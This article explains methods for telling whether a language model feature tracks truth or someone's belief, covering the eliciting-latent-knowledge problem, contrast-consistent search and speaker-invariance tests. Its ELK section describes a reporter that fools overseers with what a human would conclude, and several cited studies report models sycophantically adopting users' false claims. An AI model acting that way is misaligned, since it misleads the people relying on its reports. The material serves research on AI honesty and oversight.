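# Testing whether a language model feature tracks truth or belief by changing the speaker, persona or audience

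## The problem of telling a truth feature from a belief feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one fragment at a time. It learns mostly from text that people wrote, which contains many false statements because people repeat myths, tell lies, invent characters and argue for positions they do not hold. To predict such text well, the model needs some record of what the writer believes. It may also need a record of what is true, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to find that record of fact in a model's internal numbers, without relying on the model's answers. But a record of somebody's beliefs can look nearly the same as a record of the facts. One proposed way to tell them apart is to change who makes a claim, or who hears it, and discard any internal quantity that changes along with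 the person.

Many people wrongly believe that bats are blind. When a model processes the sentence "Bats are blind", each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a quantity read from the activations, often by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results, which amounts to measuring how far the activations lie along one direction. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes this sum and converts it into a score, for example between 0 for false and 1 for true. Researchers usually build a truth probe by fitting the weights to claims that somebody has already labelled true or false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), for example, fits its probes to 800 true and 800 false statements.

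A label records what its writer believed to be true, and no label is available for a question that no human can answer. Label-free methods instead start from contrast pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ only in whether they affirm or deny a claim, such as "Are bats blind? Yes" and "Are bats blind? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and a person can write the pair without knowing which.

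### Eliciting latent knowledge

The wider problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences end with the diamond gone and a doctored camera that still shows it on its pedestal. The predictor could hardly forecast that false picture without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation, but the diamond's owner has no access to that information.

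An obvious remedy is to add a second output to the network, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms and answers from that. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and answers with that conclusion. Wherever people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training loss and it is not obvious which one training would find. Where the people who write the labels make mistakes, the simulator fits the data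 better because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is the case the owner cares about.

The translator reads a truth feature, which is the model's own estimate of whether a claim is true. The simulator reads a belief feature, which is the model's estimate of whether some person or group would consider the claim true. A truth feature can still be wrong, for example when the model has the facts about bats wrong.

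*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the environment, the agent's decisions and the score that training maximizes, and whose arrows show what influences what. In the paper's running example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the score, and they cannot directly reward a correct answer about it. Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The agent may simulate the evaluation instead of answering honestly. The proof does not show that training will produce such a simulator.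 It also does not rule out methods that examine a model's activations and prefer one internal quantity to another, since these depend on more than behaviour.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free method of that kind dates from 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search, or CCS. For each yes-or-no question $q_i$, CCS takes the text $x_i^+$ that answers "Yes" and the text $x_i^-$ that answers "No", runs both through the model and records the activations. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe has less chance of simply detecting the last word. Finally it fits a linear probe $p$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, by minimizing

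$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to one. This term is not enough on its own, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would make it zero. The confidence term, the squared minimum, rules out that probe by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. The consistency term is still needed, because a probe that outputs 0 for every text would make the confidence term zero.

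Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this structure and that few other features of a language model would. But coherent beliefs have it too. Suppose someone gives credence $c$ to the claim that bats are blind and $1-c$ to its denial. A feature that tracks this person's beliefs has $p(x^+) = c$ and $p(x^-) = 1-c$. The consistency term is then zero, and the loss for that question is $\min\{c, 1-c\}^2$, which depends on how confident the person is but not on whether bats are blind. The loss is therefore lower for a person who is 99 per cent sure that bats are blind (0.0001) than for one who is 80 per cent sure, correctly, that they are not (0.04).

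Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that for any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, the probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ has the lowest possible loss and gives $h$ as its answers. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but whether a linear probe can express a given one, and whether the fitting procedure will find it, depends on the model, the prompt and the optimizer. To test this in practice, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, and for many random starting points CCS had learned to separate the two words perfectly. In a similar test, CCS learned to detect the stated opinion of a character called Alice.

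Adding logical constraints only partly solves this problem. Hänni's framework of February 2023 treats CCS as one instance of a general method, which is to write down the relations a concept must satisfy and then search the model for features that satisfy them. For truth, these relations could go well beyond negation to include every rule of inference or all the axioms of probability. Stricter relations would eliminate banana detectors and features that track the beliefs of someone who reasons inconsistently, but a feature that tracks the beliefs of someone who reasons well would satisfy them all. So would one that tracks popular opinion, if measured as the share of people who think a claim is true. When each person has a consistent view on every claim, those shares obey the laws of probability exactly, even if most people are wrong.

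The accuracy of CCS does not show whether it found a truth feature or a belief feature. Burns and colleagues tested it on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model whose training had included most of the test material, the CCS probe was right on 71.2 per cent of questions, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of the CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is some evidence that the probe reads more than what the model is about to output, but correctly answered examples had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. People know the answers to all these questions, so the truth and a well-informed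 person's beliefs almost always agree, and a probe that reads either one will score well.

A smaller problem is that CCS does not determine which end of the probe means "true", because a probe and its mirror image, with 0 and 1 exchanged, are equally consistent. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They suggested that conjunctions could in principle settle the question, since "P and Q" is true less often than either part.

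### How many features behave like truth

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, had seen this difficulty and argued separately in 2022 that it was manageable. He reasoned that a future model with knowledge far beyond ours would benefit from representing whether a statement is true, because the best prediction after a run of correct answers to hard questions is another correct answer. It would also benefit from representing what a human would say, since humans wrote its training text. But it would gain little from working out what Bill Gates would say about an arbitrary question unless the prompt mentioned him. Burns concluded that the model would consistently represent only a handful of truth-like features.

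One could then list candidate features by running a search such as CCS until it returns one with low loss, searching again for a low-loss feature that does not correlate with the first, and so on. Each candidate meets the logical conditions expected of truth, and any of them might be the truth feature. If the model's own belief is on the list, picking it out takes only enough information to identify one entry. Burns guessed one to three bits, which means a list of two to eight features, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 features, would make little difference. That information would come from further properties of truth that can be checked without labels. Burns's main example was how a feature behaves on questions that humans cannot answer.

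Burns warned that the models of 2022 might contain only a rough feature for what a human would call true, in which case sorting through their features would not find one for truth itself. The CCS paper has a related caveat that a probe has nothing to find unless the model is able to judge a given statement and does so while processing the text.

Huben objected in December 2022 that language models are good at role-play and so can reproduce much of the range of human outlooks. A model could have hundreds of truth-like features, one for each worldview, rather than two or three, and these would agree on much and disagree in complicated ways. Farquhar and colleagues also argued that a model can represent very many features, and that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people are useful for predicting internet text. They expected the problem to outlast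 CCS, because any logical consistency condition that the model's own knowledge satisfies will also be satisfied by a simulated person's beliefs. A better consistency condition could therefore still lead to the wrong feature.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Burns was counting the features a model computes on an arbitrary question that involves no particular person, while Huben and Farquhar et al. were mainly describing what a model can represent when the text makes it relevant. A model could have three truth-like features active on the bare claim that bats are blind, and a fourth once the text mentions Alice. Neither side had actually counted such features in a model. The experiments with Alice's opinion show at most that a prompt can make such a feature prominent. Farquhar et al. point out that their probe may instead have detected whether two words in the prompt matched,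 which would not require the model to represent Alice's beliefs.

Extra properties can also fail because a human simulator can learn to satisfy them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal for the diamond problem that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible. This is a danger when training a reporter to have the property, but it is a weaker objection to checking for the property in features that formed before anyone imposed it on them.

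### The test and the features it must sort

Whether bats are blind does not depend on who says so or who is listening, and the proposed test uses this to filter candidate features. A researcher writes many versions of a text around one claim. In some, a named person holds the claim, as in "Alice thinks that bats are blind". In others, the model plays a persona, a character given to it by a prompt or further training. In others, the model addresses an audience whose views are clear from the text. The researcher then computes every candidate feature on every version, keeps those whose value for the claim stays the same, and discards those whose value changes with the speaker, persona or audience.

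Suppose Maria thinks bats are blind, Tom thinks they are not, and most people agree with Maria. The table gives the value each candidate should ideally take for the claim "Bats are blind" when Maria is talking to Tom and when Tom is talking to Maria.

| Candidate feature | What it estimates | Maria to Tom | Tom to Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's belief | whether the person talking holds the claim true | high | low |
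| Listener's belief | whether the person addressed holds it true | low | high |
| Popular opinion | whether people in general hold it true | high | high |
| Idealized informed human | what a human would conclude with ample information and time | low | low |
| Truth | whether the claim is true of the world | low | low |

The speaker's beliefs and the listener's beliefs are speaker-indexed features, meaning that they follow whoever occupies that role in the current text. The test is designed to detect them. Popular opinion and the beliefs of an idealized informed human are fixed-believer features, each tied to one believer or group regardless of who is talking. They pass the test because changing the speaker doesn't change whose beliefs they track. Popular opinion can still be distinguished from truth on myths like the one about bats, but the idealized informed human is right about bats and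 nearly everything else people can check. The idealized human's beliefs are also harder to distinguish from truth than the human simulator in the diamond example, which reproduces the judgement of a person who has only the video and the list of actions.

How much the test narrows the candidates depends on how many of the rival features follow the speaker. If 1,016 of a model's 1,024 candidates do, the test leaves eight, which supplies seven of the ten bits needed to pick out one feature in Burns's generous case. The test may or may not remove the rivals that Farquhar and colleagues list. For example, a feature for a political party's beliefs may become active only when a party member speaks, in which case the test removes it. But if the model computes the party's view of every claim regardless of the speaker, the feature remains a candidate.

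No earlier work appears to set out this whole test. It combines Burns's call for further label-free properties with existing methods that use invariance, the requirement that a quantity stay constant under a change that should not matter. The nearest precursor is an early 2023 request for comments by Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*. They worried that CCS might recover the beliefs of a simulated agent, such as a particular human or humanity's scientific consensus. To check, they suggested prompting a model to write as North Korean state news, fitting a labelled probe for truth according to that source, doing the same for other simulated agents, and comparing the results with the feature that CCS finds. They separately proposed penalising probes that give different values to the same question under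 different prompts, but they did not combine the two ideas into a procedure that varies the believer and keeps the feature that stays constant.

A team at EleutherAI, a research group, built a relative of that penalty into a search method in spring 2023. They grouped statements with nearly the same meaning into clusters and, for a candidate direction $\mathbf{w}$, penalized the average variance of the scores within each cluster,

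$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^{+}) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_i^{-})\big]\mathbf{w},$$

where $X_i^{+}$ holds the activations for the paraphrases of statement $i$ and $X_i^{-}$ those for the paraphrases of its denial. They evaluated the method on models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the text and answer truthfully when the name is "Alice". The team fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and scored them on harder ones with Bob, using a measure on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648. A plain probe that takes the difference between the average true and the average false activation reached 0.63. The team judged that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and found that the term for negation consistency,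 the idea at the heart of CCS, did harm when they averaged over all layers.

These results are discouraging for using invariance as part of the search for features. They are less directly relevant to the proposed test, which applies invariance only to features a search has already found, and which changes the people in the text, whereas EleutherAI changed only the wording.

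## Choosing the claims and the people they are attributed to

Attributing a sentence to a different person usually changes more than who believes it. It may also change whether the sentence is true, or the person's word may give the model evidence for or against the claim. A truth feature should respond to both, so a careless choice of claims or people would make the test reject a feature that does track truth.

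### Claims with one truth value for every speaker

"I am a doctor" is true when a doctor says it and false when a plumber does. A feature that tracks truth should therefore read high for the doctor and low for the plumber, but the test would count that difference against it. *Demonstratives*, by the philosopher David Kaplan, which circulated from 1977, gives the standard account of such sentences. A sentence's character is the linguistic rule that determines what it expresses in any situation, and its content is what it expresses in a particular one. "I am a doctor" has the same character whoever says it, but its content is about Maria when she says it and about Tom when he does. Conversely, "I am a doctor" from Maria and "Maria is a doctor" from Tom have different characters but the same content. The test needs to keep the content fixed, and keeping the wording fixed does not guarantee that.

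In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine called a sentence eternal if its truth value stays the same no matter who says it or when. A writer can make most everyday sentences eternal, or nearly so, by replacing pronouns with names, adding places and dates, and saying which story a fictional event belongs to.

| Excluded claim | Why its truth can change | Usable replacement |
|---|---|---|
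| "I am a doctor" | "I" refers to whoever is speaking | "Arthur Conan Doyle had a medical degree in 1890" |
| "It is raining here" | It depends on where and when somebody says it | "Rain fell on the Woodstock festival on 17 August 1969" |
| "Liquorice is delicious" | It depends on the speaker's taste | "Liquorice root contains a substance sweeter than sugar" |
| "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" | It is true inside the stories and false outside them | "In *A Study in Scarlet*, Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" |

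The liquorice replacement changes the subject. "Tom enjoyed liquorice in 2020" would be closer to the original, but Tom knows more about that than Maria does, so his statement would be better evidence than hers. Claims about the speakers themselves are best avoided for this reason.

The truth of some sentences depends on the speaker even when they contain no obvious marker such as "I" or "here". "Football is played with an oval ball" is true in American usage and false in British usage. "Somebody has said that bats are blind" becomes true once somebody in the text says that bats are blind.

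Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also want test claims to be settled and unambiguous, which rules out "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". They need settled claims because one of their standards is accuracy, which can't be measured without known answers. The invariance test doesn't require known answers, so in principle it can use open questions. It still needs clear wording, because two economists may mean different things by "broadly correct", in which case changing the speaker also changes the claim. A drawback of settled claims, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, is that truth coincides on them with other properties, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners.

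### What each form of attribution changes

There are several ways to attach a person to a claim, and each brings in something besides a new believer.

| Form | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported speech | "Alice says that bats are blind" | Alice may be lying or joking |
| Reported belief | "Alice believes that bats are blind" | "Believes", where the writer could have put "knows", hints at doubt |
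| First-person assertion | "I'm Alice, and bats are blind" | The believer is now talking to the model, which may tend to agree with users |
| Played persona | "You are Alice. Are bats blind?" | The model has a new task and style, and often a new text format |
| Described listener | "Explain bats to Tom, who thinks they can see" | Some answers become more tactful or useful, and Tom's opinion enters the text |

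The wording of an attribution measurably affects whether a model accepts the claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood and phrased every falsehood in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. Across 18 open models, belief reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive phrasings, while appeals to authority such as "According to the World Factbook" were among the most. A test that used "believes" for Alice and "according to" for an encyclopedia would therefore change both the source of the claim and how strongly the wording endorses it.

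An unattributed claim is not a neutral baseline either. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a further statement about it was, before and after adding one new piece of information. The new information followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the models' probabilities moved 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points in the expected direction, depending on the set-up. The second wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 set-ups. In several of them it also made the probability move the wrong way more often, so a researcher could not correct for hearsay by scaling up every response by the same factor.

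Grammatical person has a larger effect. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, used 1,000 true and false sentences to build questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" and versions about a third person. The right answer is yes whether or not *p* is true. When *p* was false, the 15 models in the first version of the study answered the first-person questions correctly 54.4 per cent of the time and the third-person questions 80.7 per cent of the time.

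The final version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives the main results. Models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 per cent less likely. For third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models were 1.6 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief and the older ones 15.5 per cent. When asked only whether the user held a false belief, the models often corrected it.

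These differences in answers show that a model can treat the same question as two different tasks depending on whether it is worded with "I believe" or "Mary believes". They do not show that any internal feature behaves differently in the first person. Assistants may simply have learned to correct users, and today's models may do better. If a feature's value did change between the two wordings, a researcher could not tell whether the change of believer or the change of grammar caused it.

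Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report evidence for the same conclusion in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They added a user's wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions and found that seven models, most with around seven billion parameters, agreed with it 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Replacing "I believe" with "They believe" lowered agreement in all the models, and the first-person wording changed the final layers' activations more than the third-person wording did.

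A user is usually both a source of claims and the audience for the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separated these roles in four frontier models. They had the user make the same false claim in every prompt, but told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The claim swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases. Tests of an audience's influence can copy this design. If one prompt instead describes a listener who thinks bats are blind and another describes a listener who thinks they are not, the prompts differ in testimony as well as audience.

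Personas usually require a chat format, which can shift a probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their truth probe on plain text and tested it on statements in a chat format. It separated true from false statements almost as well as on plain text, but all its scores shifted by a constant. They therefore compared the gap between the scores of true and false statements and ignored the absolute values.

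Within a comparison, only the person the claim is attributed to should change, while the verb, grammatical person and format stay the same. Each person should also affirm the claim in half of the texts and deny it in the other half. If Alice always affirmed and Tom always denied, a feature that merely detected the name "Alice" would look the same as one that tracked the speaker's belief.

### The sentence and the token that the probe reads

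The sentence "Alice believes that bats are blind" can be true even though bats are not blind. A high value for a truth feature at the end of this sentence may be correct, because Alice may believe that they are. But the claim about bats and the claim about Alice end on the same word, so a value measured there could reflect either claim.

The solution is to add the bare claim as a separate sentence and read the probe at its last token (the final word or word fragment). The contrast pair becomes "Alice believes that bats are blind. Bats are blind" and "Alice believes that bats are blind. Bats are not blind." Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, read a truth probe in this position for a different purpose, to check whether further training had changed what a model represented as true about AI users. The denial has to go in the bare claim because "Alice does not believe that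 bats are blind" could also mean that Alice has no opinion about bats.

The attribution must come before the claim. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in "Bats are blind, says Alice", the activations on "Bats are blind" are the same whichever name follows. Any feature read from those words would pass the test, even one that tracks the speaker's belief.

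A bare claim placed right after Alice's opinion might still look like a continuation of what Alice thinks. Wording such as "Whatever Alice thinks, are bats blind? Yes" makes this less likely but may also suppress the belief feature the researcher wants to catch, so it makes sense to run both versions. Every version of a text should also mention the claim the same number of times, because Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that models changed short factual answers mainly when the user's message contained an alternative answer, and almost never corrected a mistake when the user merely agreed or asked again.

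### Testimony as evidence

Even with suitable claims and careful wording, a truth feature has a good reason to change with the speaker. A person's word is evidence, and a model that learns that a reliable person holds a claim should become more confident in it. Suppose a speaker is right a fraction $r$ of the time, equally often on true and false claims. If the model gave the claim *p* a probability $P(p)$ beforehand, Bayes' rule gives its new odds as

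$$\frac{P(p \mid \text{assertion})}{1 - P(p \mid \text{assertion})} = \frac{P(p)}{1 - P(p)} \times \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

For a claim with a prior probability of 0.5, the odds start at 1 to 1. An assertion from a speaker who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 9, giving a probability of 0.9. An assertion from a speaker who is right 10 per cent of the time divides them by 9, giving 0.1. If the prior is 0.99, the odds start at 99 to 1. The first speaker raises them to 891 to 1, a probability of about 0.999, and the second lowers them to 11 to 1, or about 0.92.

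| Probability before | After assertion by a speaker right 90% of the time | After assertion by a speaker right 10% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.082 |

A perfect truth feature would therefore vary with the speaker, especially on uncertain claims, which are the ones people most need help with. A feature for the speaker's belief would be high for both speakers, because both assert the claim. If the texts differed only in the speaker's reliability, the test would discard the truth feature and keep the belief feature.

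Current models respond to the apparent quality of a source. Shapira and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer most often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party. When the prompt stated how often the source had been right, the models adopted the wrong answer more often from sources with better records. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, however, users who claimed to be beginners or experts had nearly the same influence, with differences of at most 4.4 per cent within any model. Wang and colleagues used smaller and older models, and a user's claim to expertise is weaker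 evidence than a stated track record.

Deference to a speaker and response to evidence may also depend on some of the same weights. In two open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported agreement with mistaken users. The models then also responded less to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these were right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original selection on fresh examples. What looks like the effect of a belief feature may therefore come partly from the model's ordinary way of weighing evidence.

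### Ways to control for testimony

The simplest precaution is to use names that reveal nothing about reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each with an invented source. They named individual people by combining common American first names and surnames, excluding any combination with a Wikipedia page. Most models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts, but a person's title, gender and age had only weak effects, so swapping one ordinary name for another should change the evidence very little. Leaving the name out could matter more, because all the models preferred a fact with a source to one without. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also reverse their preferences, which is another reason to keep the number of mentions constant.

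Uninformative names make Alice and Tom equally reliable, but what they assert is still evidence about the claim. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the probability of a claim that starts at 0.5 should rise to 0.6 when Alice affirms it and fall to 0.4 when Tom denies it. Another drawback is that an unfamiliar name is unlikely to activate a feature for the beliefs of a political party or other group.

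Putting both opinions into every text can remove the remaining difference. In the earlier example of Maria and Tom, each version would state what both of them think about bats and change only who is speaking and who is listening. The total evidence then stays the same, so a truth feature should not change. This method follows from the arithmetic and is not an established procedure. It also assumes that the model gives an opinion the same weight whatever role its holder has, which may be false given the finding that users sway models more than third parties do.

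Another option is to assign the names to the claims at random and tell the model so, for example by stating that a coin toss decided each pairing. The name is then not evidence about whether the claim is true, so it should not change the model's estimate if the model uses this information. But it is also not evidence that Alice believes the claim, so a feature that tracks her belief may not change either, and would then pass as a truth feature. A story could avoid this by giving Alice a real belief that is not evidence for the claim. For example, a coin toss could decide which of two leaflets about bats she reads, and she could believe whatever it says. This version is also an inference rather than a published method.

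Declaring how reliable a source is works only if the model takes the declaration into account, and small models often do not. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option questions, sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog. Attributing the hint to a dog raised the suggested answer's log-odds by at least 2 in the two models they studied most closely, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. Even attributing it to a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by about 0.44. Both models also moved towards the suggested answer when the source's declared accuracy was 25 per cent, which is chance on four options, and when it was zero. If a truth feature responds to hints as these answers do, it will also move when the hint comes from a coin toss, and the test will reject it because of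 the model's poor reasoning.

Well-known claims reduce the problem in a different way. At a prior of 0.99, a truth feature should move by only 0.082 between the two speakers in the example above, while a feature for the speaker's belief can still swing from high to low when that belief reverses. This makes the two features easier to tell apart, but a feature that ignores the speaker on familiar facts may follow the speaker on questions where the model is unsure. The truth feature's shift is also small only on a probability scale. Multiplying the odds by 9 adds about 2.2 to the log-odds whatever the prior, and dividing them by 9 subtracts the same amount. The raw score of a linear probe, before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1, can behave like log-odds, in which case it would move as much on well-known claims as on uncertain ones.

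The last remedy is to let the evidence vary and compare the change in each feature with the shift that Bayes' rule predicts. The researcher declares the speaker's accuracy, $r$, and measures the feature on the bare claim to get a prior. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) has suitable wording, which describes a source whose reports on earlier, independently checked forecasting tasks were accurate either 95 or 55 per cent of the time. For a yes-or-no claim, the predicted change in log-odds is $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. For a four-option question, it is $\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$ if an inaccurate source picks among the three wrong answers at random.

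If the prompt doesn't state the speaker's accuracy, the researcher has to find out how reliable the model takes the speaker to be. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model judges which of two urns a chip came from, using a report from a simulated reporter who is truthful 80 per cent of the time. The model does not know this rate and may decline to assess the reporter. If it declines, the report is treated as having a reliability of 0.5 and has no effect on the model's estimate. Averaging across runs can hide these cases. A model that assigned a reliability of 0.9 in half of its runs and declined in the other half would average 0.7, a value it never used.

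A speaker's stated record on one subject may also add less to claims about another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a good record of predicting things like river levels added 25 to 27 points to claims about natural causes but only 5 to 9 points to claims about spiritual ones. The stated record should therefore concern the same subject as the claims in the test.

The more serious difficulty is that models update less than Bayes' rule predicts. When Guo and colleagues raised the speaker's declared accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent, the log-odds should have risen by 5.89, but they rose by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. A truth feature may respond just as weakly, so a test that requires the exact Bayesian shift could reject it. A looser test checks only the direction of the change. If the speaker keeps asserting the same claim, a truth feature should rise with the declared accuracy,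 while a feature for the speaker's belief should stay high.

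## Measuring whether a feature stays fixed

The test uses a table for each candidate feature, with a row for every claim and a column for every speaker. Each cell holds the feature's value for that claim when the text attributes a view of it to that speaker. A truth feature should show nearly the same pattern of high and low values in every column, whereas a feature for the speaker's belief should show different patterns for Maria and Tom, because they disagree.

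### Filling in the table

A speaker here is a person with one fixed set of views. If Alice thinks bats are blind in one text and that they can see in another, the two texts belong in different columns, because averaging them would cancel the signal the researcher wants to detect. It is convenient to pair each speaker with another who takes the opposite view of every claim, and to swap the two names in half of the texts.

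For each cell, the researcher runs the model on the attribution followed by the bare claim, once affirmed and once denied, and takes half the difference between the probe's two raw scores. For a probe that outputs probabilities, the equivalent reading is $\tfrac{1}{2}[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)]$. Taking the difference removes anything the speaker's presence adds equally to both scores. EleutherAI's probes averaged such differences over several paraphrases, and EleutherAI found that good performance often required at least taking the difference.

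The probe's weights must stay frozen throughout. If a researcher refitted the probe for each speaker, they might find one direction that works for Tom and another for Maria. This would show that the information is still in the activations, but not that any single feature stayed fixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a truth probe fails although a linear probe could still recover the truth, and recommends controls that distinguish a change in the probe from a change in the activations. Tran fitted a probe on a model's first answer, froze it, and applied it to the same questions after the user spoke again.

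A frozen probe also needs a check that it still separates true statements from false ones in each new setting. Kumar and colleagues fitted their truth direction once, on the original Qwen3-32B model, and then used it to score 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, was between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the invariance test, the same check would use settled claims that none of the speakers disputes, one column at a time. Personas created by further training are harder to test because training can rotate the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original probe where only the prompt changed and fitted new ones where the model's weights had changed.

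### Splitting the readings

Write $f(c,s)$ for the reading of claim $c$ with speaker $s$. Any complete table splits exactly into four parts:

$$f(c,s) = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_s + \gamma_{cs}.$$

The mean $\mu$ is the average of the whole table. The claim effect $\alpha_c$ is the average of the claim's row minus $\mu$, and the speaker effect $\beta_s$ is the average of the speaker's column minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{cs}$ is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting the mean and both effects. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split language models' activations in the same way, with words in place of claims and grammatical classes in place of speakers. Their interaction captured what the verb "walk" does not share with the noun "walk" or with other verbs.

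A speaker effect is harmless because it shifts every reading by the same amount, leaving the gaps between claims unchanged. For example, all readings might drop when Maria speaks because her texts use a chat format. A belief feature produces an interaction between speaker and claim. When Maria is the speaker, its reading rises for the claims she accepts and falls for those she rejects.

Averaging the square of each part over all the cells gives a claim variance $V_{\text{claim}}$, a speaker variance $V_{\text{speaker}}$ and an interaction variance $V_{\text{int}}$. The invariance score leaves out the speaker variance:

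$$\text{invariance score} = \frac{V_{\text{int}}}{V_{\text{claim}} + V_{\text{int}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the feature is fully invariant, and a score of 1 means that all the variation left after removing uniform offsets depends on who is attached to the claim. The score is new and not an established measure, but statisticians have long used similar ratios to study how well raters agree. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) defines a consistency coefficient for participants measured by several raters as the participant variance divided by the sum of participant and error variance. If claims take the place of participants and speakers the place of raters, the invariance score has the form of one minus that coefficient. A second coefficient, for agreement, adds the raters' uniform offsets to the denominator. *Intraclass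 correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends reporting both coefficients when they differ, because the gap reveals a systematic offset. For the same reason, it makes sense to report the speaker variance next to the invariance score.

When a probe gives raw scores, they are a safer choice for the split than probabilities, because converting them to probabilities can make a pure speaker effect look like an interaction. If Tom's presence adds 1 to the log-odds of every claim, the raw scores all rise by the same amount, but one claim's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and another's only from 0.990 to 0.996.

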